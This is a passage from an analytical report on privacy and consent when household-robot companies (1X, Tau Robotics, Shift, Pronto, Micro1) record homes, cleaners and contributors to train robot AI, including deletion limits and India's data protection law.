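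If 1X did apply the same policy to recordings, owners would have little control over them. The company sets no fixed period for keeping data, and one of its criteria is its "business interest in keeping such information". Depending on where they live, customers may have a right to deletion, which 1X describes as covering information "that we no longer need for lawful purposes". In a merger, sale or bankruptcy, "your information may be sold or transferred as part of such a transaction", as far as law and contract permit. Yet 1X promises in its FAQ that it does not sell the data from household tasks. iRobot made a similar pair of statements before its bankruptcy, but its customers' data was mostly floor plans, while 1X could have video of people in their kitchens to transfer.

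The timing of an opt-out also matters. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who used to head the internet and technology bureau at the New York Attorney General's Office, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, "it is virtually impossible to completely unwind". An owner can avoid this problem by opting out before the first session, but not by opting out six months later.

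### Whether 1X needs every owner's data

1X has a good argument for collecting recordings from homes. According to Contrary Research, which publishes analyses of private companies, 1X believes homes are the best place to train general-purpose robots because they are so varied, much as the variety of the internet was important for language models. Robots in homes collect data, the data improves the robots, and better robots reach more homes. An owner who lets an operator demonstrate a chore in her kitchen may also benefit directly, since GR00T 2 improved greatly with a few demonstrations of each new task.

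But this is an argument for recording in many homes, not in every customer's home. Physical Intelligence's model performed nearly as well in unfamiliar homes after training on data from about 104 others. 1X has also reduced its dependence on customers' data. The model 1X (2026) announced in January learns from internet video and then from a smaller amount of robot data, and the company says it lets NEO work with objects and in places it has never encountered. If only a tenth of the 10,000 customers agreed to share an hour a week, 1X would still collect 52,000 hours a year, more than twice the teleoperated data behind GR00T 2. The company can therefore offer a real opt-out, and Børnich's remark holds only for customers as a group.

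### Comparison with a human cleaner

Many people who could afford NEO already let a stranger into their home to clean it. A cleaner with a key can come back unannounced, read the post and steal things, whereas a NEO operator connects only at approved times and cannot carry anything away. The recording could also help settle a dispute over something broken. 1X has ruled out hot, sharp and very heavy objects for NEO, which limits the damage an operator could do. According to Robots in Life, all operators undergo background checks, and the website Boxmining reports that they are employees based in the United States. Promises like these should be in the contract, so that customers could hold 1X to them.

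NEO compares less favourably with a cleaner on privacy. A cleaner may remember an untidy bedroom and gossip about it, but nobody can copy her memory or train a product on it. In Nissenbaum's terms, households and cleaners share a norm that the cleaner keeps quiet about what she sees. That norm does not cover Expert Mode, which sends the same view to a company that may store it. The robot also stays in the house with its cameras and microphones after a cleaner would have gone home. Someone who steals a cleaner's key can enter one house, whereas a server error like DJI's could let an intruder into thousands. A remote operator is therefore probably a smaller theft risk than a cleaner but a greater risk to the family's privacy.

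Owners also choose their cleaner, and can meet her and ask for references. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, suggests that 1X should protect its operators' anonymity. That is reasonable for the workers, but owners would then have to rely entirely on 1X's vetting. Crowe doubts that humanoids will do laundry or load dishwashers by themselves any time soon, and would like 1X to sell NEO openly as a "remote maid" and be upfront about when a person is in control. This would be more honest than promising autonomy that is not ready, but it would also make operators a permanent presence in the home. An owner who had accepted them for a year or two, while the robot learned, would not have agreed to that.

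### How the public has reacted

The OECD added an entry on NEO to its register of AI incidents the day pre-orders opened. The entry, *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), cites the cameras, microphones and remote operators as risks but records no harm. Some critics worry about police access. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who imagined officers with a warrant ordering an operator to search an owner's drawers while she was out. The user conceded that this would be illegal but pointed out that a warrant could cover stored footage, a risk McGee also raised. In its privacy policy, 1X reserves the right to share personal information with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate.

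TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot "learning skills based on your in-home data". Of the 870 people who answered, 409 (47%) were unsure about the data but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, and 340 (39%) called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy. Another 73 (8%) had always dreamed of such a robot, and 48 (6%) were happy for it to train in their home. These figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The respondents chose to take part, they were fewer than one in 500 of the channel's nearly half a million followers, and none of the strongly worded answers suited someone who would accept training under certain conditions.

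People may also be more willing in practice than they are in a poll. Crowe cites Kyle Vogt, who runs a rival home-robot start-up, as saying that Airbnb and Uber raised privacy concerns from the start and became popular anyway. The 10,000 orders for NEO give Vogt's view some support, although a refundable $200 deposit is a small commitment. The orders also show only what the buyers were willing to accept, and most buyers' robots will record other people too.

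## Tau Robotics: a cleaning service that requires recording

Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, sends remotely operated humanoids to clean people's homes at a low price. Anyone who books a visit has to let the robots record it and let Tau train its AI models on the footage. 1X tells NEO's owners that they can opt out of training, but Tau doesn't give its customers that choice. Tau is open about the requirement, so the main question is whether customers consent to it freely.

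### The service so far

Tau opened the service in late July 2026, by invitation only. According to the Russian site SecurityLab (2026), in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире*, the company had raised $2.6 million, and its team of three engineers was doing a few cleanings a week. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that Tau had eight humanoids, mostly used for development. Each costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, and Tau wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. It may struggle to get enough robots. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the hardware comes from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, and that American regulators barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids the week the service launched.

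At launch, Tau charged $30 for an hour with one robot and $60 for an hour with two. Min (2026) reports in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* that the service cleaned more than 50 homes in its first month. By early November, Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that customers can now book visits of one to three hours and that Tau has added Los Angeles.

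Tau's staff bring the robots to the home. Each robot has its own operator at the company's San Francisco office, who sees through its cameras and decides when to let it work alone and when to steer it. In the summer, chief executive Alex Koch told CBS News that people still had to tell the robot even where to vacuum. By November his co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, said it could vacuum and mop without human help. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot copies the operator's motions, which sensors transmit to it.

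A reporter for MIT Technology Review booked a visit without at first mentioning being a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl said that heat had shut down the operator's equipment, and Tau waived the fee. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Newsroom America summarises the verdict as thorough but slow. At the launch, Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley, had told ABC7 that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job (ABC News, *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). The second visit suggests that they can do useful work, at least with a person in control.

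### What a customer agrees to

Cameras on the robot's head and both wrists record the entire visit, and the customer cannot turn them off. Tau also stores the robot's movements, every command from the operator, and depth data, which captures the layout of the rooms. The wrist cameras go wherever the hands go, including inside a fridge. Goldberg warned that the cameras could capture receipts and bills, and a robot that clears clutter may well have to pick up such papers. Tau has disabled the microphones, so the operator cannot hear anyone in the home but can talk through a speaker on the robot.

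The robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer adds those rooms when booking. Customers can also put any other room, area or object off limits. Tau passes these instructions to the operator, so the limits depend on a person following them. The limits also conflict with what some people want cleaned. Tammie Siew, a customer Min interviewed, was happiest to hand over cleaning the toilet, which requires letting the cameras into the bathroom.

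Tau does not blur faces, and tells customers that "there is no separate, sanitized copy" of the footage for training. It promises never to run the footage through facial recognition, build face templates or match faces across visits. This keeps Tau from tracking people by their faces, but a contractor who knows someone in the video could still recognise them.

During a visit, the live video goes only to an operator station inside Tau's building. Supervisors and support staff can also get access if there is a complaint or safety problem. Many more people may see the recording later, because Tau gives access to its engineers and to contractors who store, process or label data. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* adds that staff can open stored video from outside the building. Koch told CBS News that Tau has "full control" over its data because it uses its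 own cameras, networking and computers. But the company keeps the encrypted recordings in Google's cloud and acknowledges that its security is still developing, according to SecurityLab.

Tau keeps footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for it to be deleted. It uses the video to write a service record of what the robot cleaned, how long the job took and what went wrong, and keeps that record for seven years. Customers also grant Tau a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence to the footage, and this licence continues after they close their account. Closing an account does not delete the footage, so customers must ask for that separately. Tau says it does not sell personal information or use the footage for behavioural advertising.

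### One recording, from the visit to a deletion request

Suppose a customer books an hour of cleaning for her kitchen and living room, and her flatmate comes home halfway through. The flatmate walks past the robot's head camera while the operator is using the robot to wipe the counter. *Tau Robotics*, a page by Pebblebed, one of the company's investors, lists what the robot saves alongside the video: its joint positions, the forces on its joints, its balance and the operator's commands.

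The recording goes into cloud storage. A labelling contractor might then mark where the wiping starts and ends. Tau gives its labelling company view-only access to the footage, which should prevent workers from downloading it but cannot stop them from photographing the screen. This is a realistic risk, since the iRobot pictures leaked as screenshots.

Tau then adds the recording, including the images of the flatmate's face, to its training data and trains its model to imitate the operator's movements.

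If the customer asks for deletion on Wednesday, before any of this training, Tau can delete the video and no model will have learned from it, though the service record probably remains. If she asks two months later, Tau will delete the raw video and leave it out of future training sets, but says it cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from it. Withdrawal is therefore fully effective only until training on the recording begins, although KTVU puts the cut-off slightly earlier, when the footage enters the training pipeline. Tau describes training as ongoing, so the customer cannot easily tell whether she is in time and would be wise to ask for deletion on the day of the visit.

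A late deletion request is still worth making, because once the video is gone, no new contractor can watch it, no intruder can steal it and no prosecutor can demand it. The visit will have no influence on Tau's later models if the company trains them from scratch on the remaining footage. If it instead continues training the old model, which is often cheaper, some of the influence may carry over, even though Tau has kept its promise not to use the video again.

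Tau could avoid most of this problem by waiting, say, 30 days before training on each recording, and telling customers the date. Waiting would do Tau little harm, since it expects to need operators until 2028 or 2029. The delay would also give the flatmate time to find out about the recording and object to it.

### Whether agreement is free when the price depends on it

Tau says that recording is "why the service is priced the way it is". This is plausible, because $30 an hour is unlikely to cover the operator, the $50,000 robot and the transport staff that each visit requires. Customers are in effect providing video in exchange for a lower price. The footage also has a market value. PYMNTS cites an estimate that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, though the estimate comes from the head of a company that sells such data.

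There is a good case that this is a fair trade. Unlike a worker whose employer hands out cameras, a San Franciscan who turns Tau down loses nothing she already had. She can clean the flat herself or pay someone else. Frishberg, the founder of the rival robot-cleaning company Gatsby, puts the average price of a cleaning service in the city at $150 to $300, though he has an interest in making human cleaners look expensive. Gatsby charges a flat $150. Koch says that many of Tau's first customers had seldom or never hired a cleaner, so most of them could presumably manage without one. They can also stop after one visit and lose far less money than a NEO buyer who changes their mind.

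Tau also says openly on its website that the video is its training data and that the faces in it are unblurred. Albert Fox Cahn told MIT Technology Review he worried that iRobot's testers might never fully understand what they were agreeing to. That complaint would be harder to make about Tau. Some customers will skip the terms, but the company has not hidden the most important part. Banning such offers would take a cheap option away from people who cannot afford $150, to protect them from a choice they may fully understand.

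One reply is that Tau could offer cleaning without recording. The operator needs live video to clean, but Tau does not need to keep it afterwards. The company could sell unrecorded visits at a higher price, which would also show customers how much their footage is worth. Tau would presumably answer that it runs the service to collect data. "The only way we know to get there", it says of autonomous robots, "is to learn from real work in real homes." This is a reasonable answer for a pilot with a handful of robots. It will be less convincing if Tau becomes a large cleaning company, especially if its prices rise and recording remains compulsory. The price of a single visit by two robots has already risen from $60 to $100.

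A more serious problem is that the licence never expires and customers cannot know what it will cover. Someone who books a clean can reasonably expect her footage to train cleaning robots. But Tau is also considering home repair, mould removal, elderly care and home health care, and could use the same footage to train robots for any of these. Tau may also be sold. It is small and depends on hardware it may no longer be able to import, and a perpetual licence to video of people's homes could be one of its more valuable assets to a buyer. Its promise not to sell personal information may not prevent this, just as iRobot's did not. Consent would be more specific if the licence covered only household robots and expired after a few years.

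The argument from alternatives also weakens as Tau moves into care. Refusing to be recorded is much harder for someone who needs help to wash or get out of bed than for someone with a dusty floor, particularly if human carers are scarce or expensive. If Tau also requires recording for care, a frank explanation will not be enough to ensure that consent is freely given.

Most homes have more than one occupant, but even now the trade is fair mainly for an adult who lives alone, understands the terms and is willing to accept an open-ended licence.

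### One adult agrees for everyone at home

Tau requires an adult to be at home for the whole visit and does not accept keys or door codes, so there is always at least one person present who may be recorded. NEO's owners, by contrast, can schedule a session while the house is empty. During a Tau visit, the household can wait in a bedroom, which the robot does not enter by default, but this is awkward with small children or in a studio flat. Neighbours may also come into view, because the operator needs the cameras to get the robot up the front stairs.

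The rule does help the flatmate, because anyone present can stop the visit, not just the person who booked it. This is more power than a NEO owner's flatmate appears to have, but if she stops the visit, the customer loses the fee unless Tau chooses to refund it. Stopping also does not delete what the robot has already recorded. And because the microphones are off, the operator cannot hear her object.

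She may not realise that there is an operator. A humanoid about four and a half feet tall in a black uniform is easy to notice, but its appearance does not reveal that someone is watching through it or that Tau will keep the video. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, recommends clear signals that a robot is present and operating, and notices at the entrances to areas where robots work, with contact details for privacy questions. Tau's staff could hang such a notice on the front door when they deliver the robot.

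Getting footage deleted is harder for a guest than for the customer. Tau does not match faces, so it cannot search for a person's recordings by face. This protects guests from identification, but anyone who wants a recording deleted has to know the address and roughly when the visit took place. Tau presents deletion as something customers request, so a guest would probably have to ask the host to do it. If the host mentions the robot only a month later, the company may already have trained on the video.

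## Shift and Pronto: house cleaners who wear cameras

Shift in New York and Pronto in India send human cleaners into people's homes, and some or all of the cleaners wear cameras to collect footage for training robots. Tau's operators could not clean without live video, but these cleaners could do the same work without any recording. Both the customer, whose home appears in the footage, and the cleaner, whose movements the robots will copy, also have to agree to the recording.

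### Free cleaning in New York

Shift is the data-collection arm of Microagi, a Munich start-up. It mostly pays people to film their own work or chores. *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports about 20,000 such people in 15 countries. On 28 May 2026, Shift also began offering New Yorkers free visits from professional cleaners who wear cameras on their heads. Ars Technica's *Startup offers free home cleaning* reports that customers book a visit of about two hours by entering their address, contact details and entry instructions. The cleaners will do most household chores, including organising fridges and closets, so the cameras film inside those too. According to Herald Business, all 250 available slots were booked immediately.

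The footage may not be worth what the cleaning costs. Two cleaners who work for 90 minutes produce three hours of video. Shift advertises $20 an hour, plus bonuses, to people who film themselves, so it could get three hours from them for about $60. A cleaning in New York can cost $300 or more, according to Moneywise's *A startup says it will clean New Yorkers' homes for free*. Footage of professionals in unfamiliar homes may be worth more than footage of people in their own, but Ars Technica suggests instead that the free cleaning advertises Shift to the people it wants to recruit. Shift says the offer is for a limited time.

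### What Shift blurs and who gets the footage

Shift promises on its website, *Free Home Cleaning in NYC*, to anonymise names and faces and to blur screens, ID cards, phones and pieces of paper. Tau, by comparison, does not even blur faces. But Shift and Microagi have described the timing of the blurring in three ways. They promise on the website to do it before anyone uses the footage, and promised in the launch announcement to do it before the company processes the recording. According to the privacy policy, which Ars Technica quotes, software on the camera blurs the video before it reaches the company's servers.

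The last version would protect people best. Suppose a cleaner tidies a desk with a bank letter on it. The camera's software blurs the letter before uploading the video, so neither the contractor who labels the clip nor the AI lab that licenses it has a readable copy. Herald Business reports concern that outsiders could see private details while the company is anonymising the footage, but if the camera does the blurring, they could see only what the software missed. Someone who knows the flat might still recognise its rooms.

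Customers learn little about who buys their footage. Semafor's *AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots* (2026) reports that Microagi sells its data to AI labs and uses some in its own research. Shift tells customers that their footage will help train household robots, but Microagi's larger plans concern factories. In July it raised $55 million for a business that adapts existing robot models to particular jobs on clients' production lines. Five companies were collecting data for this programme and one was preparing to use robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microagi nabs $55M to teach factory robots how to work* (2026), though Microagi had not named any of them. Customers who are willing to help train household robots have not necessarily agreed to help automate factories.

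Shift's customers also have no clear way to change their minds. Ars Technica and Gizmodo (*A Company Will Clean Your Nasty Apartment For Free*) both looked for a way to have footage removed from the training data and found none. Tau at least deletes the raw video on request. Shift would struggle to remove footage once a lab had its own copy, and thorough anonymisation could make this harder, because the company would need a record connecting each clip to an address. Shift could keep such a record for a month and, as Tau could, withhold the footage from labs during that time.

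### A visit from Shift

Business Insider's *I let robot-trainers clean my apartment for free* (2026) describes one of these visits. The reporter was nervous about letting strangers in and hid personal belongings beforehand. Ten minutes before the appointment, Shift texted to say that a chef would also be coming. The two cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras on the brim and wires hanging down. They worked for about 90 minutes while the chef, who also had a camera, cooked a three-course lunch that included seared tuna. After half an hour the reporter was used to the cameras. The food was better than the cleaning, and a flatmate who came home later asked whether the cleaners had been there.

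The reporter had consented to the visit and knew what the cameras were for, but the chef was added at short notice. The flatmate's situation was worse, because the cleaners vacuumed all over the apartment while he was out. His face wasn't in the video, but his belongings were, and he could have hidden them only if the reporter had warned him. At the end of the day, the reporter hoped that no ID or credit card had been lying around. Shift's blurring should cover both, but the reporter couldn't check whether it had.

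Customers give permission for the recording at the appointment, which lets them see the cameras before they agree. But Shift takes payment details in advance. It charges customers who cancel with less than 24 hours' notice, and it may charge those who refuse the service once the cleaners are there. So by the time Shift formally asks for permission, refusing may cost money, and the customer would have to turn away workers at the door. Consent would be freer if Shift waived the fee for anyone who refused because of the cameras.

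### Whether a free service weakens the customer's consent

Calli Schroeder, who directs the AI and human rights programme at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, told the BBC that Shift's offer was "a diabolically creative way to sell privacy invasion". She argued that people greatly underestimate how much sensitive information home recordings capture, and that a free cleaning is "a pittance" compared with what a company could earn from the data. Her comments appear in EPIC's *Why an AI company cleaned my New York City apartment for free* (2026).

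Her first argument is stronger, because a customer booking a cleaning thinks of the dirty dishes and may not think of the prescription on the fridge or the cot in the spare room. The second is less convincing for a single visit, because the cleaning is worth several times what Shift pays other people for the same amount of video. But Microagi can license the same clip to many labs, while the customer gets only one cleaning.

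As with Tau, someone who turns Shift down is no worse off than before. But the offer affects people differently depending on what they can afford. The Business Insider reporter, who could not afford a cleaner on a journalist's salary, called the recording a "privacy nightmare" and booked anyway. A richer person with the same worries could have paid for an unrecorded cleaning. If such offers spread, it may be mainly better-off people who keep their privacy at home.

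Customers are under more pressure to agree to recording when they need the service. In October 2026, the AI lab HUMXN offered free plumbing, electrical work, and heating and air-conditioning repairs in three cities in exchange for recordings (Tom's Hardware, *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*). A family that has no heating in January and can't pay for a repair is hardly free to refuse such an offer.

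### Pronto's pilot in India

Pronto, a start-up in Bengaluru, sends domestic workers to clean, wash dishes and do laundry, often within ten minutes of a booking. In May 2026 it had 6,500 workers and about 26,000 bookings a day, according to Business Today. On 22 May the news site Entrackr reported on a memo by Glade Brook Capital, one of Pronto's investors. According to Outlook Business, Glade Brook wrote that Pronto was already "piloting real world training data with leading physical AI labs" (physical AI is the industry's term for AI that controls robots and other machines). A second investor note described Pronto as moving quickly to commercialise a business that would use its workforce to record household data for robotics labs.

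Many customers learned about the recordings from these reports, and people reacted angrily online. The journalist Harsh Upadhyay accused Pronto on X of "turning Indian homes into training grounds" for its investors' ambitions. Lachy Groom, who had led a $20 million investment in Pronto earlier that month, is also a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. The investment helps explain the suspicion, but it does not prove that Physical Intelligence receives Pronto's footage.

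Pronto replied that it was running a pilot with 0.1% of its customers. A worker came with a camera only if the customer had opted in and paid for the programme, then opted in again before that booking. The company said the camera was "impossible to miss" and that it had spent months making sure it complied with India's data protection law. Customers received the footage afterwards.

If customers in the pilot booked as often as other customers, had each worker for an hour and recorded every visit, Pronto would collect about 9,500 hours a year, which is small by the industry's standards. If it recorded every booking, it would collect about 9.5 million hours a year, nearly as much as JD.com hopes to gather in two years. So the 0.1% figure is reassuring about what Pronto had done by May, but it doesn't show much about what its investors hoped it would do. *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical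 AI*, an analysis by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, asks why Pronto would present household footage as the answer to a shortage of robot data if most customers would never take part.

SFLC.in found other parts of the reply puzzling. Pronto reportedly promised to delete the footage within 48 hours and to let only the customer see it, but a lab needs access to footage to train a robot on it. The promise may have covered only the original video, and Pronto may have kept a blurred copy for training. If so, Pronto needed to tell customers about the blurred copy.

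SFLC.in also warns that a customer's consent to a recording in case something goes missing does not cover putting footage of her kitchen in a training dataset.

Abhiraj Singh Bhal, chief executive of Pronto's rival Urban Company, said it did not record in customers' homes and did not intend to. Aayush Agarwal, the founder of Snabbit, another rival, said that "No customer's home has ever been recorded by us, in any way". But in April Snabbit tried out a proposal with Human Archive, a company that collects data for training robots. The trial took place in a training centre, not in anyone's home, and Snabbit did not go ahead with the proposal. Snabbit confirmed this to the Economic Times, in a report reposted by Infinity Compliance. The trial is consistent with Agarwal's statement, and it also shows that a service can teach robots about housework without filming customers.

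Business Standard (2026) relayed a report that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was also looking into Pronto's pilot. The ministry did not answer the Economic Times's questions, and it is unclear what came of this.

### The cleaner's consent

The public debate was mostly about customers, but the cleaner wears the camera on every recorded job, so she appears in far more footage than any one household. Even if the video never shows her face, it records her hands, pace and methods, and perhaps her voice.

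Shift's cleaners at least know from the start that recording is part of the job. They are independent professionals vetted by Shift's partners, and can presumably find other cleaning work without a camera. Pronto began recording after its workers had signed up to clean. SFLC.in found no sign that they could opt out, as customers could, or that Pronto paid them extra for the footage. It also doubted that Pronto had told them how it would use the recordings.

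On a platform like Pronto, a worker's income depends on how many jobs the app offers her, and her customers' ratings may affect that. A cleaner who would rather not wear a camera may be free to decline a job when the customer has opted in to recording, but she doesn't know whether declining will move her down the queue for the next one. If she accepts and then asks to take the camera off, she risks a bad rating from a customer who has paid for the recording. These risks can influence her choice even if nobody threatens her. Because the app promises help within ten minutes, she also has little time to decide.

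Extra pay would answer the complaint that workers are giving their data away, but it would also put pressure on them to accept recording. If a recorded job paid double, a cleaner with rent due could hardly afford to choose unrecorded ones. The pressure would increase if the platform lowered the ordinary rate over time, because double pay would become the normal wage and refusing the camera would mean a pay cut. A moderate bonus on top of a protected basic rate would leave her freer to refuse, as would a rule that the app may not use refusals in allocating work. She should also be able to set her preference in advance, so that the app matches customers who want a recording only with workers who have already agreed to make one.

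A camera can also benefit the cleaner. If a customer accuses her of stealing a ring, the video may clear her, and it could provide evidence if someone in the house mistreats her. But she needs access to the footage, which Pronto gave to the customer.

Some workers may object more to what the robots will eventually do than to the camera. SFLC.in cites a survey by the Communications Workers of America, a union, in which 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A cleaner cannot protect her job by refusing to be recorded, because the labs can train on other people's recordings. Individual consent is therefore a poor way to address this concern. Workers who negotiated together could ask for a share of the revenue from the footage, which a single cleaner on an app lacks the bargaining power to demand.

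### Asking before every booking

Pronto's rule that customers must opt in before each booking is the best feature of its pilot. A customer who signs once for all bookings agrees to recordings on many later days, when her circumstances may be different. She may be alone on Monday, for example, but have her father staying by Thursday after an operation, with his medicines on the kitchen table. If Pronto asks again on Thursday, she can refuse that recording without cancelling the service or searching the settings for a way to withdraw. If she forgets to answer, the cleaner does not bring a camera.

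Repeated questions can become a formality, however. A customer who books three cleanings a week would face the choice about 156 times a year, and would probably soon tap the same answer without reading the question. One solution is to explain the programme fully once, then ask a short, concrete question each time: "Will anyone else be at home today, and have they agreed?" This would also include the flatmates and relatives whom an ordinary opt-in leaves out. It would depend on the customer answering honestly, but would at least prompt her to ask the others.

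Even if the platform asks a customer each time, her refusal on Thursday does not withdraw Monday's video, so the app should also show her past recordings and let her delete them while deletion is still possible. Asking only the customer does not help the cleaner. If the platform asked both of them each time, either could prevent a recording without having to explain why.

### India's data protection law

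Pronto said its pilot complied with India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Under the Act, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear affirmative action. The company has to state what data it wants and why, and must offer this notice in English or any of 22 Indian languages, which matters for domestic workers who do not read English. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. After a withdrawal, the company must stop using the data and erase it, unless another law requires keeping it. The withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, so a customer could get her video deleted but would struggle to argue that Pronto's partners must retrain a model.

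Under the Act, consent covers only data that the stated purpose requires. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's contact list. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the list, because the app can provide medical advice without it. Likewise, a customer's consent to a cleaning does not cover training footage, because cleaning does not require it, so Pronto needs separate consent for training. An offer like Shift's, which gives customers no option to book a cleaning without recording, might also conflict with the requirement that consent be unconditional, although a company could argue that collecting footage is the whole purpose of the deal.

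The Act protects anyone the data can identify, including the cleaner and the customer's flatmate. One adult generally cannot consent for another, and for anyone under 18 the company needs verifiable consent from a parent. But the Act allows companies to use data without consent for "certain legitimate uses", which the Internet Freedom Foundation (2024), a digital-rights group, criticised as poorly defined. One of these covers purposes of employment, including protecting an employer from loss. A company might rely on it to film employees for security. Selling footage to a robotics lab would be hard to justify as a purpose of employment, and many platform workers are not legally employees.

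Most of these duties are not yet in force. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the provisions setting up the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect at once. Rules for consent managers, registered services through which people can give, review and withdraw consent, followed in November 2026. The duties concerning consent, notice, erasure, security and children start only in May 2027. When Pronto claimed full compliance in May 2026, nobody could yet enforce those duties. If the claim was accurate, Pronto deserves credit for complying early, but a customer who doubted it could not have complained to the regulator under those rules. Even after the duties start, companies will have up to three months to respond to a grievance, which is long enough for a lab to train a model on the footage. SFLC.in considers this response time too slow to be much help.

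Blurring could take much of the footage outside the law. The Act applies to data about a person "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data", so if nobody can be identified from a video, a company can argue that the rules on consent and erasure no longer apply. Recording would still need consent, because the camera captures faces and rooms before they are blurred. But the company might feel free to keep and sell the blurred version even after the customer withdrew consent.

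Whether this argument works may depend on who holds the video. Pronto knows which booking a clip came from, so it can identify the household for as long as it keeps that record, even if the clip shows no faces. A lab that buys the clip without the booking details may be unable to identify anyone. The same footage could then be personal data at Pronto and anonymous data at the lab. In that case, the customer would have a right to erase Pronto's copy but not the lab's, which is the one used to train robots.

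## Micro1 and Figure: people paid to film their own homes

Unlike Shift's and Pronto's cleaners, who film other people's homes, tens of thousands of people film their own for companies that sell the video to robot makers or use it themselves. These contributors have more control than a Tau customer or a Pronto cleaner because they decide when to put the camera on and can watch a clip before sending it. They lose that control when they upload the clip, often without knowing which company will buy it. Relatives who share their kitchens may never have had any control over what is filmed or sent.

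### Working for Micro1

Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, California, collects videos of housework and sells them to robotics companies. About 4,000 contributors in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month, according to Yang's CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. Micro1's recruitment page, *Get paid to record tasks you already do everyday*, invites applications from anywhere in the world. MIT Technology Review's *The gig workers who are training humanoid robots at home* (2026) reports that an AI agent called Zara interviews applicants and reviews samples of their chore videos.

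Contributors get a head mount for a phone or camera, guidance on how to film, and a list of chores, from cooking to pet care and gardening. They have to alternate between tasks and submit at least 10 hours of video a week. Micro1 tells them to move at a natural speed, keep their hands in view, and avoid showing their faces or revealing names, phone numbers or dates of birth. Arian Sadeghi, who heads robotics data at Micro1, also encourages them to film anything else they would like a robot to do. Software and a human reviewer then accept or reject each video, and Micro1 pays for the ones it approves.

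Zeus, a medical student in Nigeria who spoke to MIT Technology Review under a pseudonym, earns $15 an hour filming himself doing chores for Micro1. After a day at the hospital, he turns on a ring light, straps his iPhone to his forehead and records himself in his studio flat. He has little to film there apart from ironing, which bores him. Arjun, a tutor in Delhi, needs an hour to make a 15-minute video because he spends so long thinking of new chores. If Micro1 pays him the same rate as Zeus and counts only recorded time, he earns $3.75 for each hour he works, and less whenever the company rejects a video.

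Reece Rogers, a writer for Wired, spent a week recording chores for several such companies. In a KAZU radio interview, *He filmed himself doing household tasks* (2026), he gave $20 per hour of uploaded video as a plausible rate, or about 33 cents for a one-minute clip. For one task he tied and untied his shoes about 20 times, and he said he felt like a robot by the end of the week. He was so embarrassed by the camera that he rushed out of the back door with the rubbish and back in. He met nobody, but the camera would have recorded any neighbour he passed.

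### What contributors know about the buyers

The Micro1 contributors who spoke to MIT Technology Review all knew they were training robots, so they were better informed than Zhang Li in her sewing factory. But none of them knew exactly how Micro1 would use or store their videos, or which robotics companies would get them. Ali Ansari, Micro1's chief executive, said that because of confidentiality the company does not name its clients or tell workers which projects they are contributing to.

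Some contributors had seen others ask on the company's Slack channel whether it could delete their data. Micro1 would not tell the magazine whether it deletes contributors' data. Ansari said people opt in and "could stop the work at any time". But stopping only prevents new recordings. Someone who stops after six months at the minimum of 10 hours a week leaves behind about 260 hours of video.

To protect contributors' identities, Micro1 uses software and reviewers to remove faces and personal details accidentally captured in the videos. Rooms and belongings may still be recognisable, as with Shift's blurring.

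Contributors cannot see what robots learn from them either. Aaron Prather, a roboticist at the standards organisation ASTM International, worries that robots will pick up bad habits, because people do not always do things safely at home. Ansari replies that Micro1 rejects videos of unsafe methods, and that clumsy movements can help teach a robot what not to do. Reviewers at a data company therefore help decide which habits are safe enough to copy, and the households that will live with the robots have no say.

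### What an hour of footage costs

Micro1 is a data broker that pays for recordings, checks and labels them, and sells the result. Usually only the payment to the contributor is public, and it varies widely. Yang reports hourly wages of $5 to $20, depending on the region. Some buyers pay more for recordings of American homes because they expect to sell robots there first, and an American contributor can earn up to three times as much as one in Vietnam or India. PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026) mentions a Los Angeles man who earns $80 for two hours of footage. BriefTea's *Indian workers film daily tasks to train AI robots*, a very short summary of a BBC report, seems to say that workers in India earn $5 to $10 for eight to ten hours of recording, or between 50 cents and $1.25 an hour.

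The broker then has to discard bad footage. Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the labelling company Objectways, told CNN that only about half of what his contractors submit is usable. At that rate, a broker that pays $15 for every hour submitted spends $30 per usable hour. Paying only for approved footage reduces this to $15, but the contributor then earns nothing for the rejected hour. The broker also has to pay for labelling, which at Micro1 involves hundreds of people as well as AI.

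Sale prices are mostly confidential, but a rough estimate is possible. Ansari estimates that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world data. Micro1 alone receives about 1.9 million hours a year. If the companies spent exactly $100 million and all of it went to Micro1, they would pay about $52 for each hour of footage submitted. Other brokers sell footage too, so the average price is probably lower, unless total spending is much higher than $100 million.

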